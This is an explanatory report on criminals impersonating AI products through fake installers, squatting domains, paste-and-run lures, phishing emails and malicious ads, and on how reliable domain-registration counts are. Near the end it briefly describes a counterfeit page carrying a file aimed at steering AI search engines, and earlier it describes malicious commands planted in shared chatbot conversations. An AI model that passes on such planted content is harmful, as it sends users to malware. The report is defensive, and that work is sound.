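# Fake AI apps, extensions and downloads: how public enthusiasm for AI products is used to trick people

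## What the deception is and why AI products suit it

Fake AI apps are counterfeit AI products that criminals build to steal from the people who install or use them. The counterfeit can be a desktop program, a phone app, a browser extension, a code repository or a web page with a form. It usually carries the name and logo of a real product such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, but sometimes the product is invented. In March 2026, for example, Microsoft caught one group offering a made-up "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" that supposedly let people watch films for free.

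In a typical case, pieced together from several real ones, an AI company announces a new model on a Friday morning. That afternoon a man who has read about it wants to try it on his own computer, so he searches for the model's name and the word "download". Near the top of the results he finds a page with the company's logo, a chart of the model's genuine test scores and a button for a Windows version, which the company has not made. He downloads the file and opens it, nothing seems to happen, and he goes back to work. Meanwhile the program has copied the passwords saved in his browser, the cookies that keep him signed in to his email, and his cryptocurrency wallet, and has sent them to a stranger.

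### The parts of the trick

Security researchers use the word *lure* for the false offer that drew the man in, and *payload* for the harmful program that finally ran on his machine. His payload was an *infostealer*, malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies, files and wallets and sends them to the attacker. Push Security's *InstallFix*, a browser-security firm's analysis of one 2026 campaign, describes an infostealer called Amatera, which its makers sell to other criminals by subscription. Login cookies are as useful to the thief as passwords. A website uses a login cookie to remember that someone has already signed in, so whoever copies it can often enter the account without a password or a one-time code.

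The first file a victim opens is often a *loader*, a small program that fetches and starts other malware. This lets the criminals change the payload without rebuilding the lure. The group behind the nonexistent Windows plugin used a loader. Microsoft believes the group spread malware for several paying customers, and saw it deliver three other malicious programs besides the infostealer in the plugin campaign.

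People reach the counterfeit by several routes. In *malvertising*, criminals buy advertisements, or take over somebody else's advertising account, to send people to a malicious page or file. In *search poisoning*, they manipulate the unpaid search results so that their page ranks high. Either way, the page may sit on a *squatting domain*, a web address that contains or resembles a brand name but does not belong to the brand's owner. The Hacker News' *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures, Browser Malware* (2026) reports that the security firm Island counted 186 such addresses imitating 27 AI brands, with names such as "cluade", "preplexity", "chatlgpt" and "midj0urney" (with a zero in place of the letter o). When Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined addresses built on "openai" and "chatgpt" in early 2023, most of them hosted nothing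 malicious, though their owners could have changed that at any time.

Unlike the man in the example, the victim of a *paste-and-run lure* does not download a file himself. He sees what looks like a routine check that he is human, or an installation guide, and follows an instruction to copy a line of text into his computer's command window. The computer runs the line, which fetches the malware. Security firms call the trick ClickFix, or InstallFix when the page is a fake installation guide. Warning people is harder because many respected programming tools, including Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, also recommend installation by pasting one line from a web page. Push Security sums up the protection this method offers as "trust the domain".

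### Impersonation and break-in

This deception doesn't require anyone to break into an AI company. In June 2026, Microsoft called campaigns using the names ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude "purely abuse of AI brand names as lures" and saw no sign that the criminals had broken into any of the companies behind those products. When criminals only impersonate a brand, people who go to the product's real address normally come to no harm.

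People can get malware even when they download a genuine product from the right place, if attackers have broken into it. Earlier in 2026, attackers planted malicious code in the genuine LiteLLM, a package of ready-made code that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. Kaspersky (2026), a security firm, cites a figure of about 97 million downloads a month for the package.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of cases, from July 2025 to June 2026, that involved AI in some way and came through the company's monitoring service for businesses. Of the 38 cases confirmed as real attacks, 30 were impersonations of AI software and two were compromises of the AI software supply chain like the LiteLLM one. The sample is small and comes from one firm's customers, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to how often companies encounter each kind. Sophos still has good reason to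 separate the two, because careful downloading and ordinary malware detection deal with impersonations, while supply chain compromises call for control over which outside components a company's software uses.

Some cases fall between the two. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a fake model called "Plus 5.6" that attackers put on the real ChatGPT website using Custom GPTs, a feature that lets any user build and share a variant of the chatbot. People who opened it were led to a fake security check and a paste-and-run lure, which delivered malware that could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone. Push Security reports a similar case on Anthropic's site, where attackers' public pages drew more than 15,000 views before they were taken down. The attackers did not break into OpenAI or Anthropic, so these are still impersonations, but a careful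 visitor who checked the address would have found the correct one.

Criminals can also use a company's real mistake as a lure. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. The company blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked. According to the security firm Trend Micro, criminals who were already offering fake AI tools to programmers then used the leaked code as bait.

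### What victims lose

The scams in these accounts most often install an infostealer, but plenty of AI-branded fraud installs nothing. Microsoft describes two email campaigns from the spring of 2026, one designed to steal card numbers and the other to steal logins.

The first was a fake billing email from a sender calling itself "ChatGPT", with the logo at the top. It said the recipient's subscription to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, would drop to the free plan unless they updated their payment method within seven days. The button in the email sent the reader through a customer-management service, an Amazon address for tracking clicks and a link shortener, all legitimate, to the criminals' page, which was planted on what was probably a hacked online shop. Email filters judge a link partly by the reputation of its address, and the first address in this chain had a good one. One form on the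 page collected the person's name and address, and a second took the card number, expiry date and security code. Microsoft detected one batch of 4,500 of these emails on 5 May, nearly all sent to South Africa. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 in a day, to Switzerland, Austria and South Africa.

The second campaign ran from 20 to 22 April and reached people at more than 2,000 organisations, 62% of them in the United States, with technology companies as the largest group. The emails claimed to come from Anthropic. They falsely told recipients that they had broken the rules for using Claude, that Anthropic had opened an appeal on their behalf, and that some features would stay limited until they responded. A PDF named like an official form contained a link and an "appeal ID". The link led to a page that claimed to check the visitor's connection, then to an "Account Appeal Notice" with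 an access code. Recipients were asked to copy both the ID and the code, which makes the process feel like paperwork.

The last page was already offline when Microsoft looked. Microsoft concluded from infrastructure the campaign shared with others that victims would have seen a Microsoft sign-in screen run by an *adversary in the middle*. Such a page passes whatever the victim types to the real login service and keeps the token that the service sends back. A one-time code gives little protection, because the victim types that in too. If Microsoft is right, the thieves were using Claude as a pretext to get into the victim's work account.

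Both sets of figures measure what the criminals sent, not how many people gave up a card number or password. Sophos found the same pattern on a smaller scale, including a fake shared document that used the Microsoft Copilot name and led to another adversary-in-the-middle page. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports on criminals who used those three names to take over advertisers' accounts. Besides the money in them, these accounts give criminals an advertising budget that pays for more malicious ads.

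### From fake ChatGPT sites to fake coding agents

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people unconnected with OpenAI were registering web addresses with the chatbot's name in them. *The Growing Threat of ChatGPT-Based Phishing Attacks* (2023), by the security firm Cyble, describes an unofficial OpenAI page on social media that by February 2023 was mixing ordinary posts with links to cloned sites, where a "download for Windows" button delivered an infostealer. Cyble also found a fake payment page that collected card details and more than 50 fake or malicious Android apps using the ChatGPT icon, including one that secretly signed its victims up to a premium text-message service. In May 2023 Rosen (2023), then Meta's chief information security officer, reported in *Meta's Q1 2023 Security Reports* that about ten families of malware had posed as ChatGPT or similar tools since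 March. Some switched to other names, such as Google's Bard, when Meta caught them. By 2026 the method was much the same, but criminals were also imitating newer products. Trend Micro reported that they had been targeting programmers with fake AI tools since at least February, luring them with installation guides for Claude Code in March and a counterfeit of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April. In May Kaspersky reported more than 15,000 malware samples since January that posed as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, including the popular agent OpenClaw. About half of the AI-themed attacks that Kaspersky's products blocked in those months still used ChatGPT's name.

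### Why AI brands work as bait

Security firms give several reasons why AI products suit this deception. They have thoroughly documented what criminals do, but they mostly infer why victims fall for it.

One reason AI products suit this deception is that so many people are new to them. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within about three months, and Sophos blames the fakes on a "surge in demand" for AI software. Someone installing a program for the first time does not know what the genuine installer looks like, or whether there is one. This argument seems right, but it is not a finding. Push Security adds that AI is bringing non-technical people to tools once used only by programmers, and that these people are less wary of pasting a command, but it gives no figures.

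Product names are another reason, because they change often and follow no obvious rule. Google's NotebookLM, a research assistant, became Gemini Notebook, and a person who half remembers a version number has little chance of spotting that "Plus 5.6" is false. Microsoft found the same loader file under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi, Gemma, Manus and others, even FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. So the operators do treat AI names as interchangeable. Nobody in this literature has measured whether the frequent name changes make users easier to fool.

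Criminals also cater to people who want a model that they would have to pay for or cannot get. Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Opus 5 app delivers malware and wipes its own tracks* describes a code repository that promised a free desktop version of an Anthropic model and delivered an infostealer. In 2023 Unit 42 noted that ChatGPT was unavailable in some countries, which gave unofficial sites a ready audience there. It also found a fake site charging for what OpenAI gave away. Restricted models may create a similar opening for criminals. In *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026), the security firm BforeAI counted 3,188 lookalike addresses for Claude and Mythos over six weeks in April and May 2026. A leak had revealed the Mythos model in late March, before any release. But Claude was popular in its own right that spring, so the count cannot show how much of the interest came from the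 restriction.

Urgency is the reason best supported by timing data. The counterfeit DeepSeek V4 went up within hours of the real announcement, and Microsoft's security software recorded the first victim's download about four hours later. Microsoft attributes the success of such campaigns to curiosity about anticipated launches, but download times can't confirm why people clicked. Curiosity also doesn't explain the two email campaigns, which weren't tied to a launch and relied on fear of losing a subscription or access to a tool that the recipient might need for work. By 2026 AI companies were sending bills and enforcing rules, and criminals have long impersonated businesses that do this.

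This deception is less specific to AI than headlines suggest. Rosen wrote in 2023 that malware operators follow whatever is popular, and that they had previously used digital currency in the same way. The AI lookalikes that Island found shared some infrastructure with a set of 211 addresses that also imitated banks, insurers and a telephone company. Microsoft adds that fake invoices and delivery notices still work well. None of these firms compared how often people fall for AI lures and for invoices, so the claim that AI brands work better remains a guess.

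Placing the lure on the AI product's own website does look new. Sophos followed three campaigns against Mac users and saw the lures move from fake download sites to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT platform. The malicious command appears there as an answer from the chatbot, so readers may well trust it.

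## How closely web address registrations follow AI launches

The *launch window* is the hours to weeks after an AI release, when many people search for a product they have never installed. Criminals who want to exploit it need a page ready in time, and for many counterfeits that means registering a new web address. Registrations are dated, so security firms often count them to measure how fast criminals react to AI news. Most problems with these counts arise because the records show when someone registered an address but not why.

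### How the counting works

A *domain* is the part of a web address that somebody registers, and a *newly registered domain* is one registered recently. No single list of new domains is complete, so Unit 42 combines the lists that registries keep for endings such as .com, public registration records, and logs of the lookups that computers make before opening a site. It finds more than 200,000 new domains a day this way.

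Analysts then keep only the names that contain keywords such as "chatgpt" or "sora". They check these against the firm's security product, which sorts sites into categories such as phishing and malware, and count how many it flags. Finally, they plot the daily totals and look for peaks on the dates of product events.

The keyword filter can match unrelated domain names. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, checked about 1.36 million domains created by attackers for the names of popular websites. WhatsApp had the most matches, with 19,511, followed by Logitech, which makes computer mice and keyboards, with 5,900 for the keyword "logi". "Login" and "logistics" also begin with those letters, so many of the 5,900 probably have nothing to do with Logitech. The researchers had removed ordinary English words from their keyword list to prevent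 such errors, but that rule would also exclude "fable", which has been the name of an Anthropic model since June 2026.

The filter also misses a lot. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing addresses, only about a third of the domains contained a brand name. Even when an address includes a brand name, it may not be in the registered part. URLhaus, a public database of malware links, lists an address with "openclaw" in front of a registered name made up of generic words that suggest an official release. A domain's owner can add any prefix for free, and the prefix never appears in a feed of new registrations. Somebody registered this domain on the evening of 3 March 2026, and URLhaus sent the company that sold it an abuse complaint less than a day later.

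### ChatGPT and Sora, 2022 to 2024

The early counts come mostly from Unit 42, which reported in April 2023 that monthly registrations of ChatGPT-related domains had risen 910% since November 2022, to about ten times their starting level. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, when few people had a reason to register the name, so almost any interest would have produced a large percentage rise. Unit 42 also reported a 17,818% rise in lookalike domains in its customers' traffic logs, a figure with the same weakness.

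People registered more than 300 ChatGPT-related domains shortly after Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it was building the technology into its search engine Bing. Unit 42 also searched its customers' web traffic for the keywords and saw two large spikes, one on the day OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside programmers and one on the day it released GPT-4. Its products detected up to 118 malicious ChatGPT-related addresses a day.

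A longer study by Unit 42, published in July 2024, found about 225 new AI-related domains a day since November 2022, roughly one in 900 of all the new domains it saw. Registrations again peaked around the Bing announcement, the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and OpenAI's announcement of custom GPTs on 6 November 2023. After the Bing news, many buyers combined both companies' names in one address, as in "msftchatgpt". In November 2023, someone registered "gptsotre", a misspelling of "GPT store".

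OpenAI announced the video generator Sora on 15 February 2024. In the following week, people registered about 760 AI-related domains a day, 3.4 times the average, which adds up to some 3,700 more than usual for the week. The comparison is rough because the average covers the whole period and Unit 42 gives no figure for the week before the announcement. The buyers were reacting to a product that the public could not yet use.

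Unit 42 classed 28.75% of the AI-related domains as "suspicious", 22 times the rate for new domains in general, which puts the general rate at about 1.3%. This matches a 2019 study in which Unit 42 classed 1.27% of new domains as malicious, meaning that they hosted malware, phishing pages or the servers criminals use to control infected machines. The 2024 label also covers ransomware and, more importantly, *grayware*, meaning unwanted programs and sites that are a nuisance or a risk without being plainly malicious. Unit 42 does not say how much of the 28.75% is grayware. The 22-fold figure therefore compares a broad definition with a narrow one, measured about five years apart.

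The comparison changes greatly with other baselines. In the 2019 study, more than 70% of new domains were malicious, "suspicious" or "not safe for work", but "suspicious" included empty and parked pages, so the two studies use that word differently. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, a more recent report by Interisle, a consulting group that studies cybercrime, covers nearly 85 million domains registered under generic endings such as .com in 2025. Blocklists had flagged 10% of them by mid-May 2026, and Interisle estimates that the true share may be closer to 20%. The AI-related rate is about three times the 10% figure, but less than one and a half times the 20% figure. These comparisons are also imperfect, because Interisle used different lists and a later year. AI names are probably riskier than the average new domain, but the evidence does not support a figure like 22.

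Registrations matter only if people visit the sites, which Unit 42 tried to measure by counting lookups. It found that 35% of the traffic to new AI-related domains went to suspicious ones. Its other traffic figures are harder to use. It attributes 92.37% of all AI-related traffic to well-known legitimate services and a further 16% to 22 suspicious domains among the 50 most popular. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one must refer to a different total.

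### OpenClaw and the domain traders

Unit 42 flagged harmful sites but said little about why people had bought the rest. ABTdomain, a company that sells domain data, looked at that side of the market in *AI Domain Registration Trends* (2026). It analysed 38.6 million .com names registered between March 2025 and May 2026. It left out names with digits or hyphens, to avoid those that scripts generate in bulk. It chose .com because the price has stayed near $10 for two decades, so a discount is unlikely to explain a jump in sales.

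Unlike Unit 42, ABTdomain used a control group of names beginning with "my", which are always popular and have no connection with technology news. Their number hardly changed. The number of names containing "agent" jumped when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025 and fell back within weeks. It rose again from mid-January 2026, reached more than three times its starting level in early March, and then settled at about 1.7 times that level.

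The clearest example is OpenClaw. After Anthropic raised a trademark complaint, the project changed its name twice in a week, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then, on 30 January 2026, to OpenClaw. Within hours of the second change, registrations of web addresses containing "claw" rose from almost none to hundreds a day. Google searches for "openclaw" did not begin to rise until days later.

Despite that delay, the buyers may have been responding to demand that already existed. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected systems, independently dates the renamings to the same week as ABTdomain does. Its report *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes growth from about 1,000 installations to over 21,000 in less than a week. People who already knew the program would have searched for it under its older names. Still, a domain buyer only has to read the announcement, while a new name takes days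 to reach the wider public, so a criminal can own a plausible address before most victims have heard of the product.

Most of these early buyers probably had no such plan. ABTdomain found that 11.6% of the "claw" names pointed to a service for selling domains, compared with 2.2% of all new .com names. The true share meant for resale is almost certainly higher, since the company checked for only three of these services, and only in the first day or two after registration. Another 13.1%, slightly below the general rate of 14.2%, used one of three large hosting or network providers, which ABTdomain treats as a sign of a working site. The purpose of the remaining names, about three-quarters of the total, is unclear.

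A later episode is better evidence of speculation than either percentage. A VideoClaw address sold for $20,000 on 6 March, and an OpenClaw address sold for $55,000 on 10 March. Each sale set off a new wave of registrations, although the product had not changed. ABTdomain's business gives it a reason to find domain traders interesting, but the March waves are hard to explain except as speculation. Much of a surge like this one comes from people who hope to resell names at a profit.

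A domain that is for sale can still harm visitors. Unit 42 traced nine domains, most with names like "gemini-superintelligence", whose owner earned money by sending visitors to parking services, which fill unused addresses with advertising. The same address could lead to a harmless site on one visit and to malware, phishing or adult content on the next. One page offered an ad blocker that inserted advertisements. Unit 42 lists Sedo's parking service among those involved, and ABTdomain uses the same service to identify domains for sale. The categories "speculative" and "malicious" therefore overlap, and nobody has measured by how much in a launch window.

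CSC, a company that manages and protects corporate domains, has studied domains that resemble brand names but belong to outsiders. Its figures, published by the internet infrastructure website CircleID, cover brands in general. Of these domains, 40% carried advertising or were parked, 39% were inactive, 19% led to a live site with no connection to the brand, and 2% held malicious content. CSC adds that an inactive domain may still be able to send email, which a check of the website would miss.

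The rush to register DeepSeek names a year earlier also included speculation, jokes and fraud. ABTdomain counted 3,474 new domains containing "deepseek" after 20 January 2025, under 351 different endings, among them .beer, .baby and .bingo. It did not label any as malicious. *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025), by DomainTools, another domain-data company, gives examples of what some sites offered, including Windows malware and a browser extension that did connect to DeepSeek but also fetched and ran code from elsewhere. The most lucrative were probably fake DeepSeek cryptocurrency coins, which reached a value of over $46 million before their promoters apparently cashed out. DomainTools gives no total, so its examples don't show what share of ABTdomain's 3,474 domains were malicious.

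### When a product disappears

These events all added a product, a feature or a name, but in June 2026 Anthropic took a product away. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on the evening of Friday 12 June, together with the more advanced Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the withdrawal, and Fortune (2026) traces the order to the Commerce Department's export controls. On 1 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the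 department had lifted the controls and that access was starting to come back. For nearly three weeks, people could read about a famous model but could not use it.

BforeAI's *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban* (July 2026) describes this as an opening for criminals. The firm, which sells protection against lookalike domains, counted 117 domains that it linked to the withdrawal, 61 of them from the week of 15 to 21 June. It describes a "coordinated domain registration campaign" and calls all 117 malicious in its headline.

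The breakdown by brand gives 69 domains for Fable, 36 for Claude or Anthropic and 11 for Mythos, a total of 116, but the breakdown by date adds up to 113. Four of those 113 date from April, although BforeAI states that all the registrations fall between 1 May and 21 June. These errors are small, but they cast some doubt on how the domains were sorted.

A more serious problem is that 37 of the 113 dated registrations came before 8 June, so their buyers could not have been reacting to the launch or the withdrawal. These include most of a group of Claude-themed names about legal work and recruitment, from the second half of May, and six "stopmythos" addresses registered on 1 June. BforeAI thinks these buyers may have known in advance that the government would act. A simpler explanation is that Mythos already had opponents, because its existence had been public since March and Anthropic was restricting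 access over cybersecurity fears.

People seem to have registered these addresses for many different purposes. "Anthropicisevil" is a protest, and nobody would mistake it for an official download page. Somebody also registered "isfablestillbanned", and one site sold merchandise to people who wanted the model back. The most likely frauds are 20 .xyz addresses from 18 and 19 June that combined "fable" with words such as "crypto", "token" and "altcoin". They make up about a third of the busiest week's registrations, and one buyer may have registered them all, since they appeared together. BforeAI says that some of the 117 addresses were speculative or inactive and that several had features common in phishing, but it does not describe a working phishing page, a malware file or a victim for any of them.

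BforeAI also gives no figure for an ordinary week. "Fable" is an English word that publishers, game studios and toy shops use, so people register names containing it all the time. The withdrawal came only three days after the launch. The 61 registrations in the following week are about four times the number in the week before. We would expect an increase like this if losing a product creates demand for fakes, but we would expect much the same after the launch of a heavily publicised model that stayed online.

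The idea behind the count is still plausible, and an older case supports it better. ChatGPT is not available in China, and Unit 42 examined 13 domains, registered between October 2023 and February 2024, that offered Chinese users a way around this. Visitors got two free exchanges with the chatbot and then had to register and buy credits. The site also offered an app, and the Android version asked for access to sensitive data on the phone. Unit 42 looked at what the site and app did, not only at the domain names. However, this was an ongoing business for people without access, not a sudden response to a withdrawal.

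BforeAI predicted that the return of Fable 5 would set off a second wave of registrations. The model came back from 1 July, but nobody seems to have published a count that shows whether the prediction was right.

### Why a peak is weak evidence of an attack

Unit 42, ABTdomain and BforeAI all found that registrations jump when AI news breaks. They used different feeds and keywords, and the OpenClaw jump came within hours, so the pattern is very unlikely to be chance. People who buy domains watch AI news closely, and some of them are criminals, as the malware sites from the DeepSeek episode show.

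But Unit 42's matching of peaks to four events is not a strong test, because it leaves out the launches that produced no peak. AI companies also announce something almost every week, so most peaks will have an announcement nearby. DomainTools used a better method, choosing its events before it searched the registrations. It had an AI system pick major news events from early 2025, estimate when each one began, peaked and ended, and suggest keywords. Besides DeepSeek, the events included the Los Angeles fires and the trade war, and several scam coin sites for unrelated events looked like the work of the same people. That supports the view that many of these registrants follow whatever is in the news. Without totals, however, we can't tell whether AI launches draw more of them than other news events do.

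Domain registrations are also rising in general. TheDomains' *CSC releases their Domain Name Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the number of addresses ending in .ai as 148,000 in late 2022 and over a million in 2026, a great many of which must belong to ordinary businesses. *Domain Reputation Updates* from Spamhaus, which maintains blocklists, reports 57.1 million new domains between April and September 2026, a rise of 21.8%. Its listings of malicious and suspicious domains rose faster, by 56.6%. If the number of AI-related names grows by a fifth over such a period, that may only reflect the general rise in registrations.

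A single buyer can also create a peak. Mashood and Nabeel grouped malicious domains by seller and date, and found that 77.9% of those with usable records belonged to a batch of at least five. The largest batch had 2,168 names from one seller on one day, nearly three times the daily total that Unit 42 reported for all AI-related names after the Sora announcement. Such batches may combine several customers' purchases, but the researchers think that scripts registered many of them. BforeAI's 20 .xyz names are a small example of bulk registration. ABTdomain filters out some of these registrations by excluding names with digits or hyphens.

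Labels are least reliable during a launch window. Mashood and Nabeel measured how old attackers' domains were when they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many security products. Only 7.4% appeared within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week. The median was 60 days, and one in ten took more than 403 days. The data can't show whether criminals often wait before using a domain or security products take weeks to notice it. Either way, an analyst who labels names in the week of a launch will miss many that turn out to be harmful. Blocklists never catch some of them. Interisle's researchers, writing in CircleID, started from domains on blocklists and found 38% to 63% more that the same criminals had probably registered.

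Counting every name with a keyword exaggerates the threat, while counting only the names that a product has already flagged understates it. BforeAI's own counts vary widely with the method. Its spring count found more than 3,000 Claude and Mythos lookalikes, while its July count found 47 for the same two names over a partly overlapping period. A tracking page called *Claude phishing domains* listed 31 new lookalikes in the week to 28 November 2026, described only as names that "may be used for phishing". These three counts do not establish a trend.

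A better test would choose the events and keywords in advance, count the same words before and after each event, compare the counts with a control such as ABTdomain's "my" names, and wait several months before labelling any names as malicious. No published study does all of this for AI products. ABTdomain did not label malicious names, and Unit 42 labelled them but had no control.

Even that study would leave out counterfeits that need no new domain, such as the fake DeepSeek V4, which was a repository on an established code-hosting site, and the fake "Plus 5.6" model, which was on ChatGPT's own website.

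## How advertisements and search results lead people to counterfeits, and what the platforms do

Hardly anyone would type in the address of a counterfeit download page, so criminals put links to it in places where people already look. Google and Meta run many of these places, so they have a chance to stop the deception before anyone sees a fake installer.

### Inside a malicious search advertisement

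Search engines sell the space above their unpaid results. An advertiser opens an account, chooses which searches should show the ad, and bids against others for the position. Criminals who offer fake AI software buy ads the same way. Their first obstacle is opening an account, because Google checks the identity of most of its advertisers.

One operation passed Google's advertiser verification with what looks like a shell company. *Malicious Commands*, by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, describes a verified advertiser that ran about 400 Google ads in late 2025 for a fake version of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The advertiser, an Estonian company called CoinSun OÜ, had existed since 2019, but public records showed no significant revenue or employees. Its age probably made it look more legitimate than a newly founded company would.

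The criminals then bid to place ads on particular search phrases. In April 2026 Graphika saw a spike in fraudulent ads on searches such as "get claude code" and "claude design". Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* describes a paid result for "download claude code" that appeared above the genuine one. People who type these phrases have already decided to install something and only need to find the page. The phrases don't have to mention AI. In a campaign described in AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware*, the criminals bid on phrases like "brew install", which Mac users type when they want Homebrew, a general tool for installing software. The only connection to the AI company was the address that the ad displayed.

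Careful people have learned to check that address, so criminals get a respectable one by placing their page on somebody else's site. Duncan (2026), in *Possible ACR Stealer From Page Impersonating Claude*, a diary entry for the security training organisation SANS, found ads for fake Claude pages that often used addresses on Google Sites, Google's web-hosting service. Graphika found others on GitLab, a code-hosting service, which also conceals who registered the page. The Homebrew ads displayed the real claude.ai address because they led to pages that any user can publish there. Different fake advertisers promoted several such pages, which together drew about 25,000 views. AdGuard could not tell how many of those views ended with someone running the malicious command. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes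 ads that led people looking for Claude's Mac app to shared chats on the same site.

A click on an ad may pass through several redirects, and the final server can show different visitors different pages. Showing a harmless page to ad reviewers and the malicious page to everyone else is known as *cloaking*. Meta (2023) found malware operators with ChatGPT-themed lures using cloaking to evade automated ad review and link shorteners to disguise where links led. The fake Claude pages also varied by visitor, but to match the malware to the operating system, with separate instructions for Mac and Windows users.

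Cloaking probably explains how these ads got through, but neither Duncan nor Graphika reports what Google's reviewers saw. The reviewers may instead have seen the malicious page and found nothing wrong with it. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* describes a copy of an Anthropic help page on which the criminals had replaced some of the installation instructions. One of the new lines disguised the address from which it fetched the software, so a reviewer would have had to decode that line to know that the page was not ordinary documentation.

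The visitor lands on a page that copies the company's design and offers a malicious file or a command to paste. Graphika found that many domains in these campaigns were only days old when the ads appeared, too new for filters that rely on a domain's history.

It is hard to say how often such ads get through. Over several weeks in the spring of 2026, Duncan "reliably" found fake Claude pages through Google ads. On 25 May, one of them gave him what was probably an infostealer called ACR Stealer. *Fake Claude Download Sites Spreading Malware*, from the South Korean security firm AhnLab, also reports Google ads that put fake Claude pages at the top of the results. A researcher who knows what to search for will see more of these ads than the average person, but Duncan's repeated success suggests that Google was not catching them quickly.

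### Video generators on Facebook

Unlike a search ad, an ad in a social media feed reaches people who weren't looking for the product, so it has to make them want it first. In 2024 and 2025, a common offer was an AI tool that would turn a photograph or a sentence into a video.

*Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025) describes an investigation by Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, into a group that Mandiant calls UNC6032 and links to Vietnam. The group had been active since at least mid-2024 and ran thousands of ads that impersonated AI tools such as Luma AI, Canva Dream Lab and Kling AI. The ads sent people to more than 30 websites. Some ran on Facebook pages the criminals had made, and others on accounts they had hijacked. Visitors typed a description of the video they wanted, watched a loading bar and then downloaded malware instead.

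The reach of these ads is public only because the EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to publish the dates, targeting and reach of every ad aimed at people in the EU. Ion and colleagues looked up just over 120 of the malicious ads and found a total reach of more than 2.3 million users. The five most widely seen ads accounted for 1.1 million of that total, and none ran for more than six days.

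Reach is Meta's estimate of how many accounts saw an ad at least once. If the 2.3 million total adds up the reach of separate ads, a person who saw three of them is counted three times. The total also leaves out viewers outside the EU and the many ads that were not in the sample, so the real audience could be much larger. The number of victims must be far smaller, and Ion and colleagues warn against treating reach as a count of them.

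LinkedIn showed about ten of the ads a total of 50,000 to 250,000 times, most often in the United States. They all led to one domain, registered on 19 September 2024, a day before the first ad ran. On Facebook, the group kept changing domains and created new ads every day, usually within days of registering a domain and sometimes within hours.

*New Noodlophile Stealer Distributes Via Fake AI Video Generation Platforms* (Uzan, 2025), written for the security firm Morphisec, describes a similar scheme. Criminals used Facebook groups and pages to promote fake AI video sites that spread an infostealer called Noodlophile, whose developer was probably Vietnamese and advertised it for sale. According to SC World's *Fake image-to-video AI sites deliver novel ‘Noodlophile’ infostealer* (2025), one fake page had nearly 4,000 followers and another had the blue tick of a verified account. One post drew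 more than 62,000 views, but that figure doesn't show how many people saw the campaign or installed anything. Meta's library covers paid ads, so there is no reach figure for schemes that spread through ordinary posts.

Ion and colleagues credit Meta with removing many of UNC6032's ads from 2024 onwards, before Mandiant reported more of them. The ads could still get millions of views, because a single ad can reach 300,000 people in five days. The ad library records when an ad stopped running but not why, so some of the short runs may be due to Meta's removals and others to the criminals' habit of replacing ads.

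These criminals advertise on social media and often try to steal accounts there too. Meta analyzed malware called NodeStealer, which posed as office documents, not as an AI tool. It searched the victim's browser for a Facebook login cookie and went on to steal other data only if it found one. It then copied saved passwords for Facebook, Gmail and Outlook, and requested a list from Facebook of the advertising accounts the victim could use. It sent these requests from the victim's computer so that they appeared to come from the owner. Criminals who buy ads through a stolen account also benefit from its good standing.

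### A popup on a film site

Some malicious ads appear outside the large platforms. Microsoft traced the "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" to free film-streaming sites, where clicking the player or a popup can open an unrelated page. On 13 March 2026, visitors to such sites landed on the page that offered the plugin. The downloaded program had a name resembling that of Flux Pro AI, a genuine image and video tool. It did nothing harmful until the user ran it and ticked a box marked "Continue". Microsoft thinks the box was there to defeat automated scanners, which open a suspicious file but cannot click. Cloaking hides a page from ad reviewers in a similar way.

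According to Microsoft, that single run "targeted" more than 66,000 devices, most of them probably home computers, with Japan, South Africa, the United States and France the most affected. The figure may include people who never opened the file, or it may be close to the number of infections, since Microsoft says elsewhere that the same group's campaigns infect tens to hundreds of thousands of machines. Microsoft revoked the certificate that had made the program look trustworthy, and GitHub, the code-hosting site that held the file, removed it.

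The plugin was invented, so nobody could have searched for it by name, and its victims were looking for films. The "AI" in its name probably did little more than make a strange offer sound modern. The case also shows a gap in the defences, because Google's and Meta's checks on advertisers protect people only from ads those companies sell. Microsoft does not name the network that supplied these popups.

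### Search results and AI answers

Criminals who use search poisoning don't need an advertising account. Search engines rank a page partly by how well it matches the query and partly by signs that it can be trusted, such as the reputation of the site hosting it. Criminals exploit this by putting their page on a respected site and filling it with phrases people are likely to search for. The page for the counterfeit DeepSeek V4 included tags that combined the product's name with "download" and "installer". Four days after it appeared, it was Bing's first result for one such query, above the official page.

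The people behind that counterfeit had also added a file meant for AI search engines, which read web pages and write an answer instead of listing links. Users can compare the results in a list, but an AI search engine has already chosen among them.

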